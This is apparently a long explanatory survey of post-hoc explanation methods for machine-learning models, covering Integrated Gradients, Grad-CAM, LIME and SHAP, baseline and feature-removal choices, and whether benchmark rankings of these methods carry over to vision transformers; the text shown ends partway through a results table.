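# Explanation Methods That Generalise Across Data Types, Models and Applications

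## What is an explanation method, and what would it take for one to generalise?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A short decision tree needs no separate explanation because anyone can read it from top to bottom. A neural network with millions of parameters cannot be read this way. For such models, researchers write a second procedure that takes the trained model and one of its outputs and produces an account of how that output came about. This account is called a *post-hoc explanation* because the procedure is applied after training and does not change the model.

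Suppose a bank has trained a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. The model reads one row of a table, with columns such as income, existing debt and length of credit history, and for one applicant it returns 0.9. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation in the European Union among the rules that push lenders to give a clear reason for a refusal.

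The usual answer is an *attribution*, which scores each part of the input, such as the debt or the short credit history, by its influence on the output. The scored parts are called *interpretable units*. They are columns in the loan table, and might be words in a document or patches of pixels in a photograph. An attribution that gives the debt a high score will sound reasonable to almost any applicant, whether or not the model used the debt column. Researchers therefore distinguish how convincing an explanation looks from its *faithfulness*, which is how well it reflects what the model computes.

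### Five standard methods

**Gradient saliency** starts from an observation about linear models. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights show which pixels matter. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it by a linear function in the neighbourhood of one image $I_0$:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^\top I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

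Here $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. Each pixel's value in the map is the absolute value of the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to that pixel, or the largest such value across its colour channels. A high value means that the class score is sensitive to small changes in the pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes derivatives during training.

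A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, so a score based on it can miss an important feature. Suppose the estimated risk of default rises with debt until the debt equals a year's income, and stays level after that. For an applicant who owes three years' income, the derivative is zero, so the debt gets a score of zero, although it may be the whole reason for the refusal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler example, the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, so its gradient at $x=2$ is 0.

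Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, needs a *baseline* $x'$, a reference value that stands for a missing input. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 in the example above, the path crosses the slope before it reaches the plateau, so the input receives a score of 1, the full change in output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the output, whereas a saliency value can't be read this way. In practice, a computer approximates the integral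 with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually brought the total within 5% of $F(x)-F(x')$, though a translation network needed between 100 and 1,000.

**Grad-CAM** looks inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record in grids called feature maps where each filter found its pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, on the grounds that this layer has picked out object parts but still keeps track of position. They averaged the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight for the map, then added the weighted maps together:

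$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, because regions that lower the score for "cat" probably belong to something else in the picture. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks VGG and AlexNet, which software then stretches over the photograph. The score $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption. But Grad-CAM doesn't suit the loan model, because the columns of a table have no spatial arrangement for a feature map to preserve.

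**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, ignores the inside of the model altogether. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fitted a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. To explain the classification of a document, LIME lists the words in it and makes thousands of copies with random subsets of the words deleted. It asks the model for its output on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear function $g$ to the results:

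$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which words remain, $z$ is the corresponding document, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ limits the explanation to a fixed number of words. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

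Such scores can expose flaws that can't be detected from a model's accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

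**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) came out of an attempt to put the existing methods in order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form, a base value plus a score for each input that is present:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

They then asked for three properties. The scores and the base value must sum to the model's output; an absent input must score zero; and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. Only one set of scores has all three. It is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists had devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players:

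$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. If the inputs are added one at a time, the formula gives the change in expected output when input $i$ is added, averaged over every possible order.

### A Shapley calculation for the loan

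Let A be the applicant's high debt and B the short credit history, leaving out the other columns. The model's expected default probability is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.5 when only the debt is known, 0.3 when only the history is known, and 0.9 when both are known. The two inputs can be revealed in two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order | Added by A (debt) | Added by B (history) |
|---|---|---|
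| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | **0.45** | **0.25** |

The scores sum to 0.7, the full distance from 0.2 to 0.9. The debt alone adds 0.3 and the history alone adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 arises only when the two occur together. That part is an *interaction*, and the Shapley value assigns half of it to each. An applicant who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 cannot tell that 0.3 of the increase came from the combination.

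With two inputs the calculation needs four values of $v$. With $d$ inputs it needs $2^d$, and beyond about twenty inputs an exact answer is generally out of reach, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore samples combinations and fits a line as LIME does, but with a particular set of weights:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

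where $|z'|$ of the $M$ inputs are present. The weight is infinite when none or all of them are, which forces the fit to pass exactly through 0.2 and 0.9. The two cases in between get a weight of one half each, and least squares then gives 0.45 and 0.25 again.

LIME gives different scores from SHAP on the same four numbers because it gives more weight to cases close to the actual applicant. As the neighbourhood shrinks, its scores for debt and history approach 0.6 and 0.4, the amounts by which the output would fall if each alone were missing. These add up to 1.0, more than the change of 0.7. Both pairs of scores are valid because LIME with a narrow neighbourhood measures the effect of removing one thing from this application, while SHAP divides up the whole difference in output between this applicant and an unknown one.

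Two methods can satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients credits the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller number, while the Shapley value credits half to each. The researchers called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

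### What each method needs

The five methods make very different demands on the model, and their authors first tried them on different things.

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one explanation | First shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Gradients with respect to the input | One backward pass | One convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients with respect to the input | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Two image networks, two text networks, one chemistry network |
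| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps of a convolutional layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Convolutional networks for classifying images, captioning them and answering questions about them |
| LIME | Outputs only | Thousands of queries | Several kinds of text classifier and the image network Inception |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Sampled queries, 50,000 for one handwritten digit | Small decision trees and a convolutional network for digits |

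LIME and Kernel SHAP are *model-agnostic*, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs. Not all SHAP methods are, since Lundberg and Lee also proposed faster variants that use the internals of linear models and deep networks. Working only from inputs and outputs takes time. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but needed about ten minutes for each prediction by Inception.

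### What generalising would mean

Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with an ensemble of decision trees. The output of a tree changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the three gradient methods can't produce useful explanations. LIME and Kernel SHAP still work, so they generalise *across models*.

Next the bank adds two years of account transactions, a scanned payslip and a letter from the applicant. The input now includes several *modalities*, or kinds of data: a time series, an image and text, as well as the original table. A *modality-agnostic* method would follow the same procedure for all of them. Integrated Gradients arguably qualifies, because its formula is the same for pixels, for the numerical vectors that represent words and for descriptions of atoms, and the paper that introduced it tests all three. Generalising *across modalities* is separate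 from generalising across models, and Integrated Gradients does better at the first, since it still cannot explain the trees.

The bank may also change what it wants from an explanation. An applicant wants to know what to do differently, a developer wants to find faults, and an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on something it should not. A method generalises *across applications* if it serves all of them, or if it still works when the model moves from scoring loans to a very different task. It is easy to overestimate how well a method does this. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores in one chemistry network despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. That was very useful for a developer, but a chemist who wanted to know which part of the molecule mattered would have learned very little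 from the same scores. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state, so the applicant cannot safely infer from a score of 0.45 for debt what paying it off would achieve.

Each of these three kinds of generality has a low standard and a high one. By the low standard, a method generalises if it runs in the new setting and returns scores. The high standard also requires its output to mean what it meant before, so that a user can draw the same sort of conclusion from it.

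Gradient saliency runs on the loan table without errors, but its ranking of features can be misleading. Ranking pixels by the size of their derivatives makes sense in a photograph because all pixel values share one scale. In the loan table, income is in euros and credit history is in years. If the bank re-enters income in thousands of euros and adjusts the model to match, every prediction stays the same, but the derivative for income grows a thousandfold and income may jump to the top of the ranking. The derivatives are correct, but because the ranking depends on the choice of units, it no longer shows which features matter to the model.

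LIME can also run without producing a meaningful explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out themselves. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", LIME will score every patch of the picture, but no list of present and absent patches can express that the label depended on the tone of the whole image. The choice of baseline can also change what a score means. Sarpong and Commey show that for the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. If so, using a method in a new setting requires checking that its assumptions hold there, and a successful run doesn't establish that they do.

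### How researchers have described the gap

Longo and colleagues wrote their manifesto in 2023, when large language models had just come into wide use. It lists 27 open problems in nine categories, the first of which is explanation for new types of AI. They observed that explanation methods had so far dealt mostly with classification and regression, where models pick a label or predict a number. They also noted that how easily people can interpret a heatmap depends on the data. Anyone can see the problem when a heatmap shows that a horse classifier relied on a copyright watermark, but a heatmap over a multivariate time series or a biological sequence can be far harder to interpret, even when the same method produced it.

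Explanation methods are more obviously specialised when models combine several kinds of data. Rodis, Sardianos and Papadopoulos reported in the research magazine *ERCIM News* that the great majority of explanation methods for such models suit only particular architectures, and in many cases only particular tasks. Many are for visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture, and researchers had not evaluated these on other tasks that combine images and language. They objected to this specialisation partly because building a new explanation scheme for every model is expensive. Their article discussed the problem in the context of a European medical project that looks for signs of disease in breath samples, using data from several chemical instruments.

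The most recent of these assessments comes from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and image generators. It covers work published up to May 2025 and calls unified explanation across modalities "an emerging topic". Most research on explaining models that take both images and text had concentrated on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and few studies had examined models that hold a conversation about a picture or video. Yang and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as modality-agnostic, usable for image classification, text generation and visual question answering. But they fault gradient-based attributions for superficial faithfulness and for scores that shift when the input changes slightly. By their account, then, the method meets the low standard in all three settings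 but not the high one. They ask for standardised benchmarks that would test explanations across modalities for both fidelity and interpretability.

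## Why does a method that fits any model still depend on the data type?

LIME and Kernel SHAP can explain any model because they only change its inputs and record its outputs. But someone has to decide what the changed inputs look like, and that depends on the data type. The Shapley calculation for the loan used an output of 0.5 for when the model was given only the debt. A real loan model needs a value in every column, so the other columns have to be filled in by some rule. A rule for filling in a table of applicants doesn't work for a photograph or a letter.

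### Three choices behind 26 methods

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, all measure influence by removing parts of the input. They define each method by three choices, one of which is how to fill the gaps this leaves.

Each method needs a rule for removing parts of the input. The rule turns the model $f$, which needs a complete input $x$, into a function $F(x_S)$ that depends only on the parts in a chosen set $S$. The researcher also has to choose what to measure as parts are removed, which may be the prediction itself, the error on one prediction, or the average error over a dataset. There are usually far too many sets to examine individually, so the method also needs a way to summarise the results, such as the Shapley value or the coefficients of a linear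 fit.

The table compares LIME and Kernel SHAP with two older methods. Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time. The permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the model does.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | Prediction | Change when one part goes |
| LIME on images | Replace with a fixed value, such as grey | Prediction | Linear fit |
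| LIME on tables | Draw a different value | Prediction | Linear fit |
| Kernel SHAP | Copy values from other rows of the dataset | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Copy values from other rows of the dataset | Error over the dataset | Change when one part goes |

Any option in one column can go with any option in the others. In the longer *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the same researchers tested 80 combinations, 68 of which were new methods.

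LIME takes up two rows because it removes parts of the input differently for images and tables. Removal operates on the data itself, so even a model-agnostic method depends on the data type at this step. The later steps, measuring a prediction and fitting a line, work the same way for both because they use only the numbers the model returned.

### Units and stand-ins

Before removing anything, the researcher has to cut the input into interpretable units. A table comes with its columns, but nothing in a photograph or a sound recording fixes where one unit ends and the next begins. Some possibilities are:

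| Data | Unit | Stand-in for a missing unit | What the stand-in may resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Patch of similar pixels | Black, grey or blurred pixels | A dark or out-of-focus object |
| Text | Word or part of a word | Nothing, or a placeholder symbol | An ungrammatical sentence |
| Table | Column | Column mean, or a value from another row | A person who could not exist |
| Audio | Time window or frequency band | Silence | A pause in speech |
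| Time series | Time window or whole channel | Zero, or random noise | A disconnected sensor |

Finer units are harder to score, though they look more informative. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treated the explanation as a message that reaches the researcher through a noisy channel, with each masked query as one use of the channel. To identify which $k$ of $d$ units matter, a method needs $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits of information, and each query supplies only a limited amount. Finding 5 important patches among 50 takes about 21 bits, while finding 5 among 1,000 takes about 43. They proved that when the required bits per query exceed what a query can carry, the probability of error tends to one, whatever fitting algorithm is used. A fixed number of queries therefore cannot reliably recover a sufficiently detailed heatmap.

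Explanations of even two electrical recordings of the body can need different units. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) adapts Integrated Gradients to heart signals and scores each lead of the electrocardiogram at each moment. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression and brain waves, averages the scores over time to get one value per channel. It also tries two baselines. One is a flat line at zero, which represents no signal. The other is random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its temporal patterns.

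Text poses a more basic difficulty, because words are discrete. An image method can learn a mask with values between 0 and 1 and multiply the pixels by it, but a quarter of a word is not a valid input. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) had to split its text classifier in two and apply the mask to the numerical vectors that represent the words, so moving the method to text required access to the inside of the model.

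### How a baseline can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model computes a risk score $f=2a+b$, where $a$ is debt in tens of thousands of euros and $b$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant with $a=3$ and $b=4$ scores 10. The gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so Integrated Gradients multiplies $a$'s distance from its baseline by 2 and $b$'s by 1.

| Baseline $(a',b')$ | Output at baseline | Score for debt | Score for missed payments | Sum |
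|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × (3 − 0) = **6** | 1 × (4 − 0) = **4** | 10 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2 × (3 − 2) = **2** | 1 × (4 − 1) = **3** | 5 |

Debt matters most with the baseline (0, 0), which gives scores of (6, 4), but missed payments matter most with (2, 1), which gives (2, 3). Both sets of scores are correct and satisfy completeness. The first explains why this applicant is riskier than someone with no debt and no missed payments. If (2, 1) is the average applicant, the second explains why this one is riskier than average. Switching to another method doesn't remove this dependence on the baseline. The Shapley value, for example, gives the same scores from the same baseline because this model has no interactions.

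*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a potential advantage because it makes clear what comparison the scores are based on. Another response is to use many baselines. Expected Gradients, an earlier method described in *FRInGe* (2026), averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the data. This makes the scores less dependent on any single baseline, but they still depend on the chosen distribution. If the two baselines above get equal weight, the average scores are (4, 3.5) and debt ranks first. If (2, 1) gets three times the weight of (0, 0), the average scores are (3, 3.25) and missed payments rank first.

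The effect is large in real image models too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports tests on 500 photographs with the network ResNet18. On a faithfulness measure where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) contains evidence that no single baseline is best for all images. With a variant of Integrated Gradients, switching from a black baseline to uniform noise reduced the overlap between heatmap and object by 31% on one vision network, EVA-02, but produced the best overlap of any baseline on another, ResNet101.

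### Off-manifold inputs

Real photographs are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and researchers often picture this part as a curved surface, or manifold. An *off-manifold input* is an artificial input unlike anything in the data the model was built for, such as a photograph with half its patches blacked out. The model still returns an output, but that output may reflect how the model extrapolates more than it reflects the missing patches.

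Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the prediction flipped to "healthy". LIME or SHAP would count that flip as evidence that the irrelevant parts mattered. Masking systematically pushes predictions towards one class. Sridhar and colleagues measure this *missingness bias* by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. They also warn that a dishonest developer can use the bias to hide a model's use of race or gender from perturbation-based explanations.

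In text, deleting a word can create the feature that the model detects. For example, if a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, deleting almost any word will make the sentence ungrammatical, so almost any word will seem important. *LIME-LLM* (2026) lists this task among those where LIME's deletions are most harmful, and replaces the deletions with fluent alternatives written by a language model.

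### More careful ways to remove an input

**Zeros** are the simplest stand-in, but they fail wherever zero is already meaningful. Covert and colleagues explained a classifier of white handwritten digits on a black background. The gap at the top of an open "4" distinguishes it from a "9", but the gap always gets a score of zero because its black pixels are already zeros, so replacing them with zeros changes nothing.

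**Means** avoid the extremes, but Covert and colleagues showed that using them amounts to assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. The models people want explained are rarely linear. A mean can also be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises this concern about the average state of a physical system. The same problem affects yes-or-no columns, where homeownership might average 0.4 although every entry is 0 or 1.

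Blurring an image leaves it looking more natural but removes only fine detail. A blurred mountain is still recognisable, so Covert and colleagues do not count blurring as full removal.

**Conditional sampling** fills the gap with values that are plausible given everything that remains. Kernel SHAP ignores the remaining inputs when it copies values from other rows, and may give a 20-year-old applicant a credit history of 30 years. A conditional generator, a model trained to complete partial inputs, would avoid such combinations. The corresponding removal rule averages the model's output over all plausible completions:

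$$F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Covert and colleagues proved that this is the only rule that agrees with the original model on complete inputs and obeys the laws of probability for the actual data distribution. That is a strong argument for the rule, but not a decisive one. Suppose a model uses only income, and postcode reveals income perfectly. Learning the postcode changes the expected output as much as learning the income, so under this rule the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. Kernel SHAP's rule gives postcode no credit. An auditor looking for hidden proxies may prefer the equal split, while a developer who wants to know what the model computes will not. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the inputs are independent.

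Conditional sampling also needs a good generator for each kind of data, and its realistic replacements can hide the effect of removing a single feature. When Covert and colleagues approximated conditional sampling on the digits, removing any one pixel hardly affected the model because the surrounding pixels made up for it, so the heatmap was mostly noise. Removing pixels in groups, as the Shapley value does, gave a much clearer heatmap.

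Another approach leaves the masked inputs unchanged and corrects the model's outputs. MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, takes the model's class scores $z$ and computes $Wz+b$, with $W$ and $b$ fitted so that a masked input gets the same class as the clean original. With two classes, only six numbers need fitting. On eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias by more than retraining the model did. But the experiments still used a different removal rule for each data type, with black patches for images, a dummy word for text and column means for tables. The fitting target is also debatable, because random masking sometimes hides the tumour itself, yet MCal is still fitted to predict "tumour" in those cases. Lower bias therefore does not establish that the scores are more faithful.

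The usual tests cannot easily settle the choice of removal rule, because they also remove inputs. Covert and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 100 digits and measured how much the classifier's error grew, with more growth counting as better. In each test, the Shapley scores based on the same removal rule as the test did better. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, scores based on zeros got 10.3 and those based on the conditional approximation got 4.4. When the test used the conditional approximation, they got 0.5 and 3.2 respectively.

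### Training a model on masked inputs

If a model is trained on inputs with gaps, such inputs are no longer off-manifold. Covert and colleagues proved that an ideally trained model of this kind reproduces the conditional rule if the gaps are chosen independently of the data. When the original model cannot be changed, a researcher can train a second model to imitate it on inputs with gaps.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built this idea into a language model with eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B. The model learns by restoring words, or parts of words, that a placeholder has hidden at random. The proportion hidden varies from none to all, so the model learns what it means to have no information at a position. To score an input word $i$ for its influence on an output word $y$, they hide it and measure the change in the score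 $\ell_y$ that the model assigns to $y$:

$$\alpha_i=\ell_y(\mathbf{x})-\ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. *Validity* requires the model's training to have prepared it for those interventions. A perturbation method with an off-manifold baseline fails validity, and a gradient can fail agreement because it describes only the effect of tiny changes.

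*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) assumes that replacing a word with a mask symbol introduces no off-manifold artefacts, but Sridhar and colleagues list mask symbols among the replacements that often do. Under Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, which view is right depends on whether the particular model was trained with that symbol.

Scores computed from valid inputs can still mispredict how the model behaves when several features are removed together. In the loan example, removing debt and credit history separately lowers the output by amounts that add up to 1.0, but removing both lowers it by only 0.7. Adding the one-at-a-time scores would overstate the combined fall by 0.3, even if the bank had trained its model on every kind of gap. A claim of faithfulness therefore has to specify which interventions it covers.

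Training with masks also can't help someone who needs to explain a finished model. It may be acceptable for a new model, since Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### When text and tables meet

The bank's model might read an applicant's letter along with the table. SHAP's software removes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol, and a table entry by replacing it with values from other rows. *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models* (Burton and Al Moubayed, 2023) examines what happens when a developer writes the whole input out as text, such as "Runtime (Minutes): 98", and gives it to a language model.

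SHAP then applies the text rule to everything. Language models split numbers into pieces, so masking could turn a film's runtime of 98 minutes into 8 minutes. SHAP also scored column names and punctuation, which are the same in every example and so cannot explain differences between examples.

To fix this, Burton and Al Moubayed removed a whole table entry and filled it from other rows before writing the sentence for the model. They compared the two procedures on the same language models, using up to 100 examples from each dataset. The average rank correlation between the two orders of importance was only 0.46, where 1 means identical. Keeping the procedure fixed and switching to a different language model gave correlations of about 0.7, so the masking rule affected the ranking more than the choice of language model did.

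The new procedure also gave more consistent explanations across versions of one model retrained with different random seeds, scoring 0.853 against 0.659 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, this check used only one dataset of job advertisements, and consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model. Even with the new procedure, removing a word is not equivalent to removing a table entry, because a symbol replaces the word while a range of realistic values replaces the entry. If the letter scores higher than the table, part of the difference may come from these removal rules.

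### The same techniques beyond inputs

*Feature attribution* scores inputs, *data attribution* scores training examples for their influence on an output, and *component attribution* scores internal parts of the model, such as neurons or layers. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that these three fields have developed much the same techniques under different names.

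| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one and compare | Occlusion | Leave one out and retrain | Causal tracing |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear fit | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The parallels are useful because a solution in one field may transfer to another. Methods in all three fields require a lot of computation, for example, and better sampling could help each of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would rather keep the fields separate because each has its own goals and standards of comparison. They also acknowledge that their scheme leaves out some methods, including sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary.

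Researchers who share a technique must still choose which components to study and define what it means for one to be absent. A component may be a single neuron, a layer or a whole subnetwork. Causal tracing runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, then restores one component's clean activation in the corrupted run to measure how much of the original output returns. Its scores therefore depend on how the researcher corrupted the input, much as Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline.

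Retraining a model without one training example measures that example's effect and seems to need no baseline, but doing this for every example takes a lot of computation. Influence functions, a standard shortcut, estimate the effect from derivatives instead. *Integrated Influence* (2025) shows that they contain a hidden baseline. For models trained on squared error, they implicitly compare the real dataset with one in which the model's own predictions replace the correct answers, so that training on the examples would no longer change the model's parameters. According to the paper, a poor baseline gives poor attributions here too, and it proposes a way to select one.

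## Do rankings of methods carry over to new architectures and data types?

Explanation methods often give different answers when run on the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had met it in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree on them, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

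Benchmarks can also help people choose an explanation method. Researchers run many methods on the same models, score the explanations and rank the methods. Most benchmarks have used convolutional networks and photographs, so their rankings are useful for other models and data only if the order carries over.

### How benchmarks score an explanation

Nobody has a correct explanation of a large network's output to compare against. Benchmarks therefore test for properties that a correct explanation should have.

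**Faithfulness** tests usually remove inputs and watch the model's output. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, describe the best-known test, deletion. It removes inputs in order, starting with the highest score, and averages the output along the way:

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}m\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scoring parts, and $m$ is the model's output for the class in question. A good ranking makes the output drop early, so a low average is better. A variant removes the lowest-scoring parts first, so a high average is better.

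Other tests check the size of the scores as well as their order. The table applies three tests to the scores for the debt and the credit history in the loan example, which came from SHAP and from LIME with a narrow neighbourhood. The estimated risk was 0.9 with both inputs known, 0.3 without the debt, 0.5 without the history and 0.2 without either.

| Faithfulness test | SHAP | LIME | Better method |
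|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: the output should drop early | (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25 | (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25 | Tie |
| The scores should add up to the total change, 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | SHAP |
| The scores should equal the fall when one input is missing, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.45 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0.4 | LIME |

The same two explanations of the same model get three verdicts. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the various measures of faithfulness as inequivalent.

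**Localisation** tests check whether the explanation highlights the right object. The Pointing Game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. A stricter version measures the share of the total score inside the object's exact outline. Both assume that the model uses the object, so a correct explanation of the horse classifier that relied on a watermark would fail.

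**Robustness** tests change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. Max-Sensitivity records the largest change, so lower is better, but a method that produced the same map for every image would get a perfect score. **Complexity** tests measure whether a few input features account for most of the total attribution.

### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested in *Does Explainability Transfer?* whether rankings of explanation methods from a convolutional network, ResNet-50, hold for seven vision transformers, a newer type of image model. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and uses *attention*, in which each patch takes in information from other patches according to weights that depend on the image. The seven differ in which patches can exchange information.

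The thirteen methods are Integrated Gradients and five other gradient methods, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, LIME and two other methods that hide parts of the image, and two that use attention weights. The benchmark applied all of them to the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset with an exact outline of each object. It measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computing time.

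Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network, then calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of networks. The mean correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation.

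The table shows how far Grad-CAM fell, with VarGrad for comparison. VarGrad adds noise to many copies of the image and measures how much each pixel's gradient varies across them.

| Network | How distant parts of the image interact | Grad-CAM: peak inside box | Grad-CAM: share inside outline | VarGrad: share inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Layers of local filters | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
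| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within shifting windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
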